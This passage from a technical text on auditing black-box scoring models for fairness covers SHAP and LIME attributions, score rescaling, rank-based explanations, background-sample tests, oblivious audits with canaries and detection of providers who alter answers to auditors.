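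The correction increases the sample the auditor needs. Detecting an average attribution of 0.02 took 784 people in the earlier example, but takes about 1,046 with three methods. If the auditor also tests four protected features with each method, there are 12 tests, and the sample rises to about 1,370 people. The correction has to include every combination the auditor tries, even those left out of the final report.

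Testing in a fixed order avoids the need for a larger sample. The auditor runs the most trusted test first, at the full 5% significance level, and goes on to the next only if that result is significant. Liu and Yang used this approach for their two main questions. It suits an auditor who wants a second method to confirm a finding, but not one who wants LIME to catch what SHAP missed, because testing would stop if SHAP found nothing.

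Requiring SHAP and LIME to agree reduces false alarms but misses more real effects. If each method has an 80% chance of detecting an effect and a 5% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent, both detect the effect only 64% of the time and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.25%. But two methods that use the same background data or similar artificial queries can easily be wrong together, so false alarms may fall by less. It is better to pair SHAP with a test that uses different evidence, such as comparing real applicants' scores when they are submitted alone and in a list.

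## Does rescaling scores make small differences visible?

Yuan and Dasgupta also suggest score rescaling, in which the auditor transforms the scores the provider returns to spread out close values, then computes the attributions from the transformed scores. Most transformations need no new queries. But the auditor needs to see scores, because rescaling a yes-or-no answer only relabels its two values.

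### Linear, log-odds and rank scales

Linear stretching moves the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1:

s′ = (s − min) / (max − min)

The log-odds scale spreads out scores near 0 and 1:

s′ = ln(s / (1 − s))

A rank scale keeps only the order. For a person in position r on a list of n people, it is

s′ = (n − r) / (n − 1)

A quantile scale is similar, but it replaces each score s with the share of a fixed reference population that scores s or less. The table shows how the four applicants' scores change between the single queries and the list.

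| Applicant | Score | Linear | Log-odds | Rank scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 → 0.88 | 1.000 → 0.943 | 2.197 → 1.992 | 1 → 2/3 |
| B | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.943 → 1.000 | 1.992 → 2.197 | 2/3 → 1 |
| C | 0.60 → 0.55 | 0.143 → 0.000 | 0.405 → 0.201 | 1/3 → 0 |
| D | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.000 → 0.143 | 0.201 → 0.405 | 0 → 1/3 |

The gaps of 0.02 and 0.05 both become about 0.205 in log-odds, because A's odds (from 9 to 7.33) and C's odds (from 1.5 to 1.22) fall by the same factor. On the rank scale, both gaps become one third.

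Converting scores to log-odds stretches differences most near 0 and 1. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a model with two redundant cues for the same prediction. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The stretching is weakest in the middle of the scale, where cut-offs usually lie, and a shift of 0.02 around a score of 0.5 becomes only 0.08. Close to 1, log-odds magnify even trivial differences. Scores of 0.999 and 0.9999, for example, end up 2.3 apart. A score of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so the auditor also has to cap scores below 1.

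The one-third changes on the rank scale are large only because the list is short. Among 10,000 applicants, swapping two neighbours moves each of them by 0.0001. On a quantile scale, the change is roughly the shift in score times the density of scores. A shift of 0.02 stays 0.02 if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but becomes 0.1 if they are spread evenly from 0.6 to 0.8.

### Signal and noise

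Linear stretching multiplies both the difference the auditor is looking for and the noise around it by the same number. The ratio of σ to δ in the formula for the number of observations therefore stays the same, and the earlier example still takes 784 people.

Stretching the scores changes the result only if the auditor keeps the limit fixed. The four applicants' scores span 0.35, so a limit of 0.05 on the stretched scale corresponds to 0.0175 on the original one. With 100 people and a true average change of 0.035, the chance of exceeding the limit rises from 23% to 81%, but the chance of flagging a model with no effect also rises, from about 1% to 38%. The auditor could get the same result by lowering the original limit to 0.0175.

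Whether a rescaled gap exceeds the limit also depends on the other applicants' scores. If a fifth applicant scores 0.05, the range grows to 0.85 and the rescaled gap between A and B shrinks from 0.057 to 0.024, so it no longer exceeds the limit.

Converting scores to log-odds doesn't make small changes much easier to distinguish from noise. If A's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01, a change of 0.02 is two standard deviations. Near a score of 0.89, the conversion stretches both the change and the standard deviation about tenfold, so the change is still about two standard deviations.

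Converting scores to ranks can make matters worse, because it makes every gap between neighbouring scores the same size. Four people with scores of 0.9000, 0.8999, 0.60 and 0.30 have rank-scale values of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the first gap, 0.0001, counts as much as the last, 0.30. If each score carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, the top two swap places in about 47% of repeated queries. Each swap moves both people by a third of the scale, so an auditor who judged the changes on this scale would often suspect an honest provider.

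### Averages after rescaling

Rescaling doesn't help when a model only reassigns a fixed set of scores. The reassignment leaves the four applicants' average unchanged on all three scales, at 1.199 in log-odds, 0.521 on the linear scale and, as always, 0.5 on the rank scale, so group membership still gets an attribution of zero.

The order of averaging and rescaling matters in other cases. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives an example with two equally likely log-odds, 0 and 4. Their average is 2, but averaging the corresponding probabilities and then converting the result to log-odds gives 1.05. The log-odds option in SHAP's software averages the probabilities first. For the four applicants, it converts the average probability of 0.7325 to log-odds of 1.007, which is again the same before and after the reassignment.

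Converting each score to log-odds before averaging can reveal changes that leave the average score the same, unless they only reassign existing scores. Suppose A's score rises from 0.90 to 0.92 and C's falls from 0.60 to 0.58. The average score is still 0.7325, so SHAP's log-odds option, which converts the average, shows no change. But the average of the individual log-odds rises by about 0.04. For this check, an auditor has to convert each score before passing it to the explanation software.

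### Effects on honest features

A nonlinear transformation also changes the attributions of features that the model uses openly. For example, under the model f = 0.5 + 0.4a + 0.09b, a person with a = b = 1 scores 0.99, and a single reference record with a = b = 0 scores 0.5.

| | a, in score | b, in score | a, in log-odds | b, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution if a joins first | 0.40 | 0.09 | 2.20 | 2.40 |
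| Contribution if b joins first | 0.40 | 0.09 | 4.23 | 0.36 |
| Attribution | 0.40 | 0.09 | 3.21 | 1.38 |
| Share of the total | 82% | 18% | 70% | 30% |

The model hasn't changed, but b's share of the credit rises from 18% to 30%. In log-odds, b's contribution also depends on whether a is already present, so the two features seem to interact even though the model just adds them. The explanation is correct for the transformed model, but the provider runs the original. For a logistic regression, which adds features in log-odds, the false interaction appears in probabilities instead. An unused feature still gets exactly zero under ordinary filling, because adding it changes none of the scores.

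Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, measured how often the choice of scale changes an explanation. They simulated a million cases for a model with two independent features, whose contributions to the log-odds had standard deviations of 2 and 1. They then computed Shapley values for the log-odds, the probability and the accept-or-reject decision.

| Outputs compared | Opposite signs | Different top feature |
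|---|---|---|
| Log-odds and probability | 6.45% | 3.53% |
| Probability and decision | 17.51% | 3.42% |
| Log-odds and decision | 21.63% | 6.95% |

With both standard deviations a hundred times smaller, log-odds and probabilities agreed almost perfectly, because the curve that connects them is nearly straight over a short range.

Small attributions are particularly sensitive to the choice of scale. Kumar and Chandran consider a person who is exactly average on both features, in a population whose average log-odds are above zero. Both attributions are zero in log-odds but positive in probabilities, because learning a feature's value reduces the uncertainty about the score. With average log-odds of 1, their formulas give about 0.07 for the first feature and 0.02 for the second. The choice of scale alone can produce a difference as large as the one between A and B.

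The effect also appears outside simulations. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) found that the same model's most important features ranked differently in log-odds than in probabilities. Converting to log-odds doesn't make every model additive, however. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, the linear fit behind the attributions had a median R² of only 0.33 on one task even after the conversion (1 is a perfect fit).

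### The 2023 workflow

The rescaling proposal comes from earlier work on explaining rankings. In *A Human-in-the-loop Workflow for Multi-Factorial Sensitivity Analysis of Algorithmic Rankers*, Yuan and Dasgupta (2023) argue that ordinary Shapley values suit rankings poorly because they compare each candidate with an imaginary average candidate, while a ranking score means little unless it is compared with the other scores on the list.

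Their workflow has a ranking phase and an explanation phase. In the first, the user chooses how the attributes are distributed in each protected group and how much weight each attribute gets. The software simulates candidates, scores them with a weighted sum and sorts them, and can repeat this many times. In the second phase, it shows three kinds of attribution side by side, so that the user can see how they respond to different data, weights or parts of the ranking:

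- ordinary Shapley values for the score
- standardised values, which divide every score and every attribute's contribution by the sum of all scores on the list
- rank-relevance values, which divide up (1 − r / r_max)^p, where r is the candidate's position, r_max is the last position and the user chooses p.

Yuan and Dasgupta tested the workflow on two groups of 40 simulated candidates with two equally weighted attributes, repeating the simulation 200 times. Group A had an advantage in attribute 1. In all three methods, attribute 1 contributed more than attribute 2 among the top 40 candidates. An exponent of p = 20 gives first place among the 80 candidates a relevance of 0.78, tenth place 0.07 and fortieth place about one millionth. With this exponent, the contributions of both attributes in group B fell almost to zero, because group A held most of the top positions.

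The workflow's developers built it to help people understand rankings and did not test it against manipulation. It has clear weaknesses as a defence. Standardising divides each score by the four applicants' total of 2.93, which shrinks the gap between A and B from 0.02 to 0.007. The rank-relevance method multiplies all of a candidate's contributions by the same factor, so their proportions don't change. Both methods also need the weights in the scoring formula, which an auditor with black-box access doesn't have. The workflow uses protected attributes to generate the data but not to score candidates, so it would attribute nothing to a hidden use of group membership.

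Pliatsika and colleagues later extended the method to real data. They measured fidelity, which is 1 minus the error in the outcome implied by the attributions, with the error expressed as a share of the largest possible difference. The score version of the method reached 0.85 on the computer science ranking but only 0.14 to 0.64 on other datasets, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for SHAP. The rank version did better in another test, where only it and the team's own method, ShaRP, consistently gave similar explanations to items with similar features and positions.

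### Explaining ranks and selections

Instead of rescaling the score, the auditor can explain the outcome it leads to. ShaRP does this by changing the value function:

v(S) = E[rank of (x_S, X_rest)] for a rank

v(S) = P(rank of (x_S, X_rest) ≤ k) for a place among the top k

Suppose that the background records are split equally between the two groups, and that A would score 0.90 and come first in the list if A were in group 2. The table shows what group membership contributes when it is added to the coalition last.

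| Output explained | Before group joins | After group joins | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.89 | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| Rank | 1.5 | 2 | half a place lower |
| Chance of the only place | 50% | 0% | −50 points |

Losing a 50% chance of the job is harder to dismiss than a contribution of 0.01 to the score. As before, the ranks have to come from the provider's own list. The software also has to submit each altered record separately, alongside the other real applicants, because reassigned ranks would cancel out if all the altered records were in one list.

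Rank attributions are easy to check against the actual rank. For Texas A&M, ShaRP starts from rank 94.5, the middle of the list. The four research areas improve that rank by 20.8, 19.5, 18.7 and 2.0 places, which gives 33.5, close to the actual rank of 34.

A high fidelity score can accompany large errors in rank. For a ranking of 3,348 people in Alaska by predicted income, an exact calculation took about 1,957 seconds per person. Using 20 background records and stored results reduced this to 9.45 seconds, with a fidelity of 0.994. Pliatsika and colleagues divide rank errors by the length of the list, so this score means an average error of about 20 places. Limiting coalitions to three features as well cut the time to 3.39 seconds, but fidelity fell to 0.856, an average error of about 480 places.

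Rank explanations may be easier to understand, but the evidence is weak. In Pliatsika and colleagues' user study, seven people who saw rank explanations answered 73% of the questions correctly, and six who saw score explanations answered 67%. With 22 questions each, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

*RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) explains the order of a whole list instead of one person's position. For each coalition of features, it replaces everyone's left-out features with the same background values, ranks the list again and compares the new order with the original using Kendall's τ. Suppose the provider's model puts the four applicants back in the order A, B, C, D when everyone is given the same group. Two of the six pairs then differ from the original list, so τ is 1/3. Restoring the true groups raises τ to 1, so group membership contributes 2/3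 when it is the last feature added. Comparing whole orders reveals a reassignment that leaves the average score unchanged.

The demonstration used an invented hiring model that multiplies the scores of graduates from one university by 0.7. In one test, this moved the strongest of four candidates from first place to third. Only RankingSHAP gave the university more importance in this list than in an otherwise similar list with no graduate of that university. SHAP applied to scores gave a high attribution to meeting the job requirements on a list where everyone met them. But a 30% penalty is far larger than the changes to the four applicants' scores.

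Heuss and colleagues also measured how far each method misplaced the three most important features on two search datasets.

| Method | 46 features | 136 features |
|---|---|---|
| RankingSHAP | 0.1 places | 0.7 places |
| SHAP on scores | 2.7 places | 24.1 places |
| LIME on scores | 10.9 places | 13.4 places |

The comparison favours RankingSHAP because the reference answer was a more precise calculation of the quantity RankingSHAP estimates. It shows that score attributions are a poor substitute for list attributions, but they may still describe the scores accurately.

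*RankSHAP* (2024) also produces one attribution per feature for a whole list and bases its value function on measures of ranking quality. Pliatsika and colleagues object that such methods don't suit lending or hiring, where each person needs an explanation. Heuss and colleagues' method can focus on one person's position, but it still alters everyone's records at once.

### Explaining a preference between two people

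If A and B compete for one place, the auditor may only need to know why B ranked higher. ShaRP explains this by replacing one person's features with the other's. In the computer science ranking, Georgia Tech came fifth and Stanford sixth, although Stanford had higher values in three of the four research areas. Systems research moved Georgia Tech up five places relative to Stanford, but the other areas almost cancelled this out, so a difference of one place can result from much larger contributions that offset each other.

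*Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (2022) warns that subtracting one person's SHAP attributions from the other's is correct only if a single score for each item explains all the preferences, which it says seldom happens in practice. Among the four applicants, for example, attributions from single queries add up to a 0.02 lead for A, but B comes first in the list.

An auditor can also look for a group effect in the ranking, without artificial queries. Yan, Shetiya and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Rankings with Hidden Group Bonuses*, search for feature weights and group bonuses that reproduce an observed order. In their example, a university ranks eight applicants by 2 × test score + SAT score and adds 5 points for those from underprivileged backgrounds. The bonus lifts two of the three who receive it by two places each. The method uses only the scores and the final order to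 infer who received a bonus and how much. The search is computationally hard in general, but Yan and colleagues solved it for about 300,000 records with one or two bonus groups.

The auditor can learn little about the size of the bonus from the order of the four applicants alone. If the auditor starts from the single-query scores, any bonus for group 2 between 0.05 and 0.35 produces the order B, A, D, C. The method also assumes that the provider adds up weighted features, so a more complicated honest model could fail to fit.

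### Choosing and declaring a scale

Kumar and Chandran advise choosing which output to explain according to how the organisation uses the model. They recommend explaining the decision if a bank uses the model to accept or reject applicants, and the probability if the bank uses it to estimate default rates. By the same reasoning, an auditor should explain selection when the number of places is fixed, and rank when people read down a list. SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* also says that the relevant scale depends on the situation, and that log-odds are better for adding and subtracting evidence.

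Kumar and Chandran show that attributions for decisions jump at the cut-off, so two almost identical applicants can get very different explanations. An auditor who explains decisions should therefore report the score attributions as well.

The comparison group can matter as much as the scale. Sudjianto and Burakov describe a simulated applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of their available credit. The delinquency contributed most to the shortfall in the applicant's score when the comparison was with a broad sample of applicants who had just passed. When the comparison was with those with more similar delinquency histories, who used 27% of their credit on average, credit use contributed most. The official interpretations of Regulation B, a US rule on credit decisions, describe comparisons both with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and with all applicants,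 so the rule doesn't settle which group to use.

The auditor's plan should therefore specify, before any results are in:

- the output and the formula, including any cap on log-odds or exponent for ranks
- whether the software averages before or after the transformation
- the comparison group, the list and the treatment of ties
- the limit in the new units.

The limit on how far a score may shift is easy to get wrong after rescaling. A limit of 0.05 in log-odds corresponds to a shift of about 0.0125 at a score of 0.5, but only 0.0045 at 0.9. A quantile scale makes the limit easier to set. An auditor who tolerates 100 changed decisions among 10,000 applicants can use a limit of 0.01 however close together the scores are, whereas a limit on the score itself has to be smaller when the scores are closer together.

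For ranks, the plan should also state how often two people must swap places in repeated queries before the swap counts. With noise of 0.001, two people whose scores differ by 0.0001 swap places almost half the time, but people whose scores differ by 0.02 would almost never swap by chance. Each scale the auditor tries counts as another test when correcting for false alarms.

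## What can an auditor check when the provider controls the data and the answers?

If the provider has chosen the background data, or gives the auditor answers from a different model than the one its customers use, the auditor needs evidence the provider hasn't selected, such as the full dataset, the answers ordinary users receive, or the decisions themselves. Changing the scale or the explanation method doesn't help in either case.

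### Testing a sample of background data

Attributions depend on the background data, so an auditor who receives a sample from the provider should check whether it represents the full data. Laberge and colleagues consider a company that keeps most of its records private but gives the auditor the model's score for every record, along with a small sample of complete records. The auditor can then compare the scores in the sample with those of the remaining records.

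The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two cumulative distributions. If F(x) is the share of scores at or below x, the test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

For samples of n and m records, the 5% test rejects when D exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m)). With two samples of 200, the limit is 0.136. The test would reject, for instance, if half the scores in one sample and about 64% of those in the other were at or below 0.6. It misses a true gap of 0.136 nearly half of the time and reaches 80% power at a gap of about 0.18. Comparing the provider's 200 records with the complete list of scores, instead of another 200, lowers the limit to about 0.096.

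The Wald test compares averages:

z = (sample mean − full mean) / (σ / √n)

The test rejects at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With 200 records and σ = 0.2, that means the sample mean has to be off by more than about 0.028.

Laberge and colleagues ran both tests on each of two groups, so they divided the 5% by four. On honest samples, the combined check raised a false alarm 3.8% to 5.0% of the time, within the intended 5%. But they found that such tests could miss samples chosen to lower a protected feature's attribution, partly because the tests compare only scores, while attributions also depend on the features behind the scores. Larger samples would help detect small shifts, but the limit falls slowly as samples grow. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and all move by 0.02, the gap between the curves is 0.02, and the limit falls that low only with about 9,200 records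 in each sample.

Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, add tests that also use the features. A supervisory authority with access to the full dataset measures the distance between that dataset and the provider's sample. It then does the same for many random samples of the same size, and flags the provider's sample if it is further from the full dataset than 95% of them. They use three distance measures, some on decisions and group membership alone and some on all the features, plus a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for seven tests in total.

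They measured the power of these tests by looking for the highest disparity ratio between the groups' approval rates that a sample could show while passing all seven.

| Dataset | True ratio | Highest undetected, 10% sample | Highest undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Moving house | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
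| Public health cover | 0.32 | 0.35 | no increase |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Doubling the sample helped on every dataset, but on three of the seven an unfair model could still reach the usual limit of 0.8. These are worst cases, which assume that the provider knows the tests. They also concern approval rates, so they are weak evidence of how well the tests would protect an attribution. Combining tests was worthwhile, because some samples that did well on one distance failed on another. But each extra test, like each extra explanation method, raises the chance of a false alarm, so an authority should calibrate the whole set together.

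### Letting the auditor draw the sample

Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors not to let the provider choose the sample freely. If the auditor draws it, most of this testing becomes unnecessary. The provider first fixes a numbered list of all its records, then the auditor picks numbers at random and the provider hands over those records. The number of complete records the auditor sees does not increase, so privacy is less of an obstacle than it might seem.

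Random sampling can't fix an incomplete customer list. An auditor who knows some customers from another source, such as complaints, can check whether they are on the list. If the provider has left out 1% of its customers at random, looking up 299 known customers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one who is missing. This check is less reliable if people who complain differ from those left out.

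Attributions still vary by chance with the sample of background records. According to Laberge and colleagues, some of the explainers in SHAP's library cut background datasets of more than 100 records to a random sample of 100. If a protected feature's contribution varies between background records with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error with 100 records is 0.02, as large as the difference between applicants A and B. Reducing it to 0.005 takes 1,600 records and sixteen times as many queries.

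### Comparing the audit interface with what users see

An honest sample is of little use if the provider gives the auditor different answers from those it gives other users. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta monitored the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements and removed the advertisements those searches found. An auditor can't detect such a difference by repeating queries through the same interface, because the answers may all agree with each other.

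*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing the answers a service gives through two routes. The auditor queries the interface built for audits, collects answers to matching cases from the public website or app, and counts the mismatches. If the answers should agree exactly, one mismatch shows that something is wrong.

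Usually the match is imperfect. A recruitment service might have a field for gender in its audit interface, while its public site takes only CVs. The auditor can guess gender from first names, but some mismatches will then be the auditor's own errors. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used a rule based on the last letter of a name, which was right for 94.2% of the names in their test. If p is the accuracy of the match and g the share of compared answers that the provider has altered, the expected mismatch rate is

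g × p + (1 − g) × (1 − p)

An honest provider still produces mismatches in 5.8% of comparisons, or about 7 in 127. Under a binomial distribution, it would produce more than 12 mismatches less than 5% of the time, so the auditor flags any provider with 13 or more.

| Compared answers altered | Expected mismatches in 127 | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7.4 | 3% |
| 6% | 14.1 | 66% |
| 10% | 18.6 | 94% |
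| 32% | 43.3 | almost 100% |

The published experiment used US census data and a model whose disparity ratio was 0.24. When the provider alters 32% of answers, it reports a detection rate of 70% with 127 comparisons out of 750 queries, and 100% with about 340 comparisons. The 70% doesn't fit the formula, which gives almost certain detection at 32%. One possible explanation is that the 32% is a share of the answers for women whom the model had refused, while the comparisons cover everyone. An auditor should base the sample size on the altered share of all compared answers.

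The method assumes that the provider does not recognise the auditor on the public route, and that the estimate of the match's accuracy comes from an outside source such as a census. Auditors can make recognition harder by changing their network addresses and behaving like ordinary users. The estimate must come from outside because a provider that could understate the accuracy would raise the number of mismatches the auditor tolerates.

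SHAP's artificial queries are also hard to send through a public website, since the form may reject impossible combinations such as a 19-year-old with 35 years of service. Agreement between the website's answers and the audit answers therefore supports the audit answers only for realistic people. This is enough for conditional Shapley values estimated by regression, which use only realistic inputs.

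### Checking answers against prior knowledge

Where no public route exists, the auditor may still know roughly what a competent model would answer. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose a test based on this knowledge. The auditor collects records labelled with the correct outcomes, sends them to the provider, and measures the disparity between groups and the error rate. If the disparity exceeds the limit, the model fails for unfairness. An error rate above a threshold τ suggests that the provider has altered its answers, since such an inaccurate model would be of little use to its customers.

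The method assumes that the provider's real model has an error rate below τ, so an honest provider never fails the audit, and that a dishonest provider changes as few answers as it can. The chance of detection depends on the ratio of δ to τ, where δ is the distance from the auditor's own labels to the nearest set of answers without a disparity. Detection is certain when δ equals τ and impossible when δ is zero, because accurate answers would then already show no disparity. The method therefore works only where the correct outcomes differ between the groups.

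The theorem is optimistic about large audits because it assumes that every plausible set of answers is equally likely. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all of these sets lie close to the boundary, where a small change makes them implausible. If δ is a fifth of τ, the probability of detection is about 74% with 100 records, and detection is practically certain with 1,000.

In experiments on employment data from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities, a provider could conceal a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The researchers set τ from the most accurate model they could train and tried audits of 100 to 5,000 records. As the audit grew, the difference a provider could conceal shrank towards zero for one easy task, recognising a smile, but in the other three settings a provider could still conceal some difference even in the largest audits.

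Suppose the provider's model is wrong 18% of the time and the threshold τ is 20%. In an audit of 1,000 people, the provider can change 20 correct answers to wrong ones without exceeding the threshold. Those changes can shift the gap in approval rates between two groups of 500 by 0.04. Adding more records doesn't help, because the number of permitted changes grows with the audit. Only a tighter threshold helps, and that requires a task on which honest models make similar numbers of mistakes.

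### Hiding which records count

A provider that can see exactly which records the auditor will use needs few changes. Each altered answer moves a group's approval rate by one divided by the size of the group, so the minimum number is

(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

In an audit of 400 people, half from each group, two altered answers hide an excess of 0.01. The oblivious audit, published in August 2026, makes this harder:

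1. The auditor and the provider agree on a long list of candidate records.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the table of answers by sending a digest, a short code that would no longer match if the table changed.
3. The auditor chooses records at random and retrieves their answers by private information retrieval. The auditor encrypts the position it wants, the provider computes on the encrypted request, and only the auditor can read the result.
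4. The auditor calculates the gap, and compares a few answers with ones it already knows from elsewhere. These known cases are called canaries.

The provider can't tell which records count, and the auditor learns no more answers than in an ordinary audit. The encryption adds very little time. Each retrieval took 1.1 milliseconds from a 128 KiB table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers.

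If the provider alters a share r of the answers and fails to recognise a canary with probability q, an auditor using k canaries detects the manipulation with probability 1 − (1 − q × r)^k. The next table gives the published results for 50 canaries and q = 0.8, when the provider wants to hide half of the gap.

| Dataset and groups | Gap | Smaller group | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, oblivious audit |
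|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 34% | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.148 | 19% | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card clients, sex | 0.028 | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 0.008 | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The theorem behind it gives a number of altered answers sufficient to pass with a chosen probability, but doesn't prove that fewer would fail. That number was unattainable in these experiments, so the table assumes that the provider removes the entire gap instead of half of it. For COMPAS and race, that means 156 altered answers among 2,778 candidates. If approval rates are near 50%, about 94 would give the provider an 80% chance of passing under the normal approximation, and 50 canaries would then catch it about 75% of the time, which is only slightly better than 68%.

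The protocol relies mainly on the canaries, and the auditor needs a source for their answers, such as the public route. The canaries are the only protection against a provider that commits to one set of answers for the whole list and gives its customers another. Because both sides must agree on the list beforehand, the protocol is better suited to comparing real people's outcomes than to computing SHAP explanations, each of which may need hundreds of thousands of recognisably artificial records.

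### How far a model can change after passing

Even if the provider answers honestly, an audit's results apply only to the model that was audited. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculate how much worse a provider could make its model afterwards without contradicting any answer it gave. They assume that the provider knows the audited records and can deploy any model that gives the same answers as the old one on those records.

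Two kinds of decision can widen the gap: refusals in the advantaged group, which could become approvals, and approvals in the disadvantaged group, which could become refusals. If there are N of these and the auditor has checked B records, the gap can grow by at least

(N − B) / size of the larger group

or by zero if B exceeds N. The formula allows the auditor to spend every query on a decision of this kind. An audit that must also give a fair picture of the model can't do that. If the auditor takes half the records from each group, and the gap in the audited records must be within a tolerance α of the true gap, the numerator becomes N − (B/2) × (1 + t), where t is the true gap plus α.

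Suppose 1,000 people are split into two equal groups, with approval rates of 60% in the first and 50% in the second. The first group has 200 refusals and the second has 250 approvals, so N is 450. The gap in approval rates is 0.10 at the time of the audit and could in principle reach 1. The table shows how much the gap can grow, with a tolerance of 0.05 in the middle column.

| Records audited | Best possible choice | Balanced, within tolerance | Random, on average |
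|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 450 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The size of the audit matters far more than the tolerance. Raising α from 0.05 to 0.20 lowers the figure for 100 records only from 0.785 to 0.77. For a bank with a million customers, even 10,000 well-chosen records would leave room for an increase of 0.88 at the same approval rates. (A further formula, for audits that needn't be balanced, is less informative here, because the tolerance cancels out of it when the groups are equal.)

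An auditor with few queries should cover the smaller group first, because each changed decision there moves the approval rate more. One change moves the rate by 0.01 in a group of 100, but by only about 0.001 in a group of 900. The basic formula divides by the size of the larger group, so it can understate the risk when the groups are unequal. If those 1,000 people were split 900 to 100 with the same approval rates, the formula would put the minimum risk at 0.43 for an audit of 25 records, but the true minimum is 0.65.

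Real models are less flexible than the theory allows. In experiments on student grades, German Credit and COMPAS, the changes stayed below the calculated minimums. Logistic regression on COMPAS could change little after about 50 records had been audited. A small model can't change its answer for one person without changing it for similar people. But a provider can add exceptions around a model, so an auditor shouldn't rely on this limit without knowing the whole system.

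If the auditor hid which records it was checking, the provider couldn't keep only those answers fixed while changing others. The auditor could then retrieve the same records in a second oblivious audit and compare the answers. If the model has changed 1% of its answers, 299 randomly drawn records give a 95% chance of detecting a change. Legitimate updates would also show up, so the provider should declare them.

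### Measuring outcomes directly

The decisions that people actually receive are harder to stage than answers to an auditor. To detect a difference δ between two approval rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power at the 5% level, each group needs

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

For a gap of 0.02 near an approval rate of 50%, that is 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0004, or 9,800 people per group. A gap of 0.05 near the same rate requires 1,568 per group, and a gap of 0.02 near a rate of 10% requires about 3,500. A large majority group only partly compensates for a small minority group. For the 0.02 gap near 50%, the smaller group needs at least 4,900 people, however large the other group is.

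An auditor has to find applicants through a source other than the provider's own summary. The auditor can ask applicants for their decision letters, but those who were refused may be more willing to reply. If refused women respond more often than refused men, the survey will show a gap between men and women even if the model treats both alike. A regulator with the power to demand records can avoid this by drawing names at random and confirming some of the decisions with the applicants.

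An auditor can measure a gap in outcomes between groups without knowing its cause. In the case Laberge and colleagues describe, the auditor finds a gap, and the company replies that it comes from acceptable features that happen to differ between the groups. The auditor then uses SHAP to test that reply. If the auditor explains one group's scores using the other group as background data, the attributions, averaged over people, add up to the difference between the groups' mean scores. This total should match the gap the auditor measured independently, so comparing the two checks the data as a whole. The comparison can't show whether the protected feature has the right share of the total.

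Equal approval rates don't rule out use of the protected feature either. If a lender used sex only to reorder applicants near the cut-off and left both groups' approval rates unchanged, an auditor comparing those rates would not detect it, even with 9,800 people per group.

### What explanations alone can establish

In their May 2026 survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard call methods such as SHAP and LIME "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness", meaning that no such method can prove that a model applies the same criteria to every group. In their view, better algorithms wouldn't help, because these methods use only the model's inputs and outputs.

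Their proof uses a model that behaves unfairly towards real people but fairly at every point the auditor queries, so an explanation computed from those points is the same as for a fair model. This requires the auditor's queries to differ from real people's records. Most of ordinary SHAP's queries do, but an auditor who also submits realistic records breaks the assumption, because a model can't give two answers to the same record unless it recognises the auditor, which the comparison of two routes would test.

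The formal statement also needs a definition of what the model does to its customers that doesn't rely on its explanations. Popoola and Sheppard call a model fair if, among people with the same relevant features, its explanations do not depend on the protected group. By this definition, two models that produce the same explanation for every person are either both fair or both unfair.

They also argue that data can't settle whether a model is fair, because fairness is a causal question and each person is observed with only one sex or race. Data indeed can't show how a person's life would have differed with another sex or race. But an auditor can change the sex in a record and query the model again. This is an experiment on the model, so it needs no theory of society. The auditor does need causal knowledge to decide whether occupation or postcode is an acceptable reason for a difference.

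Explanations computed from a provider's answers can't by themselves show that customers get the same answers. A finite number of queries also can't rule out that the model follows a different rule on inputs the auditor didn't query.

### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography could let an auditor check that the explained model is also the deployed one. The provider would commit to its model by publishing a hash of the weights. With each answer, it would send a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced that answer. The proof would reveal nothing else about the model. The auditor would require these proofs for the queries used to compute an explanation, and customers would receive them with their decisions. If 1% of decisions came from some other model, checking 459 randomly chosen decisions would give a 99% chance of finding at least one without a valid proof.

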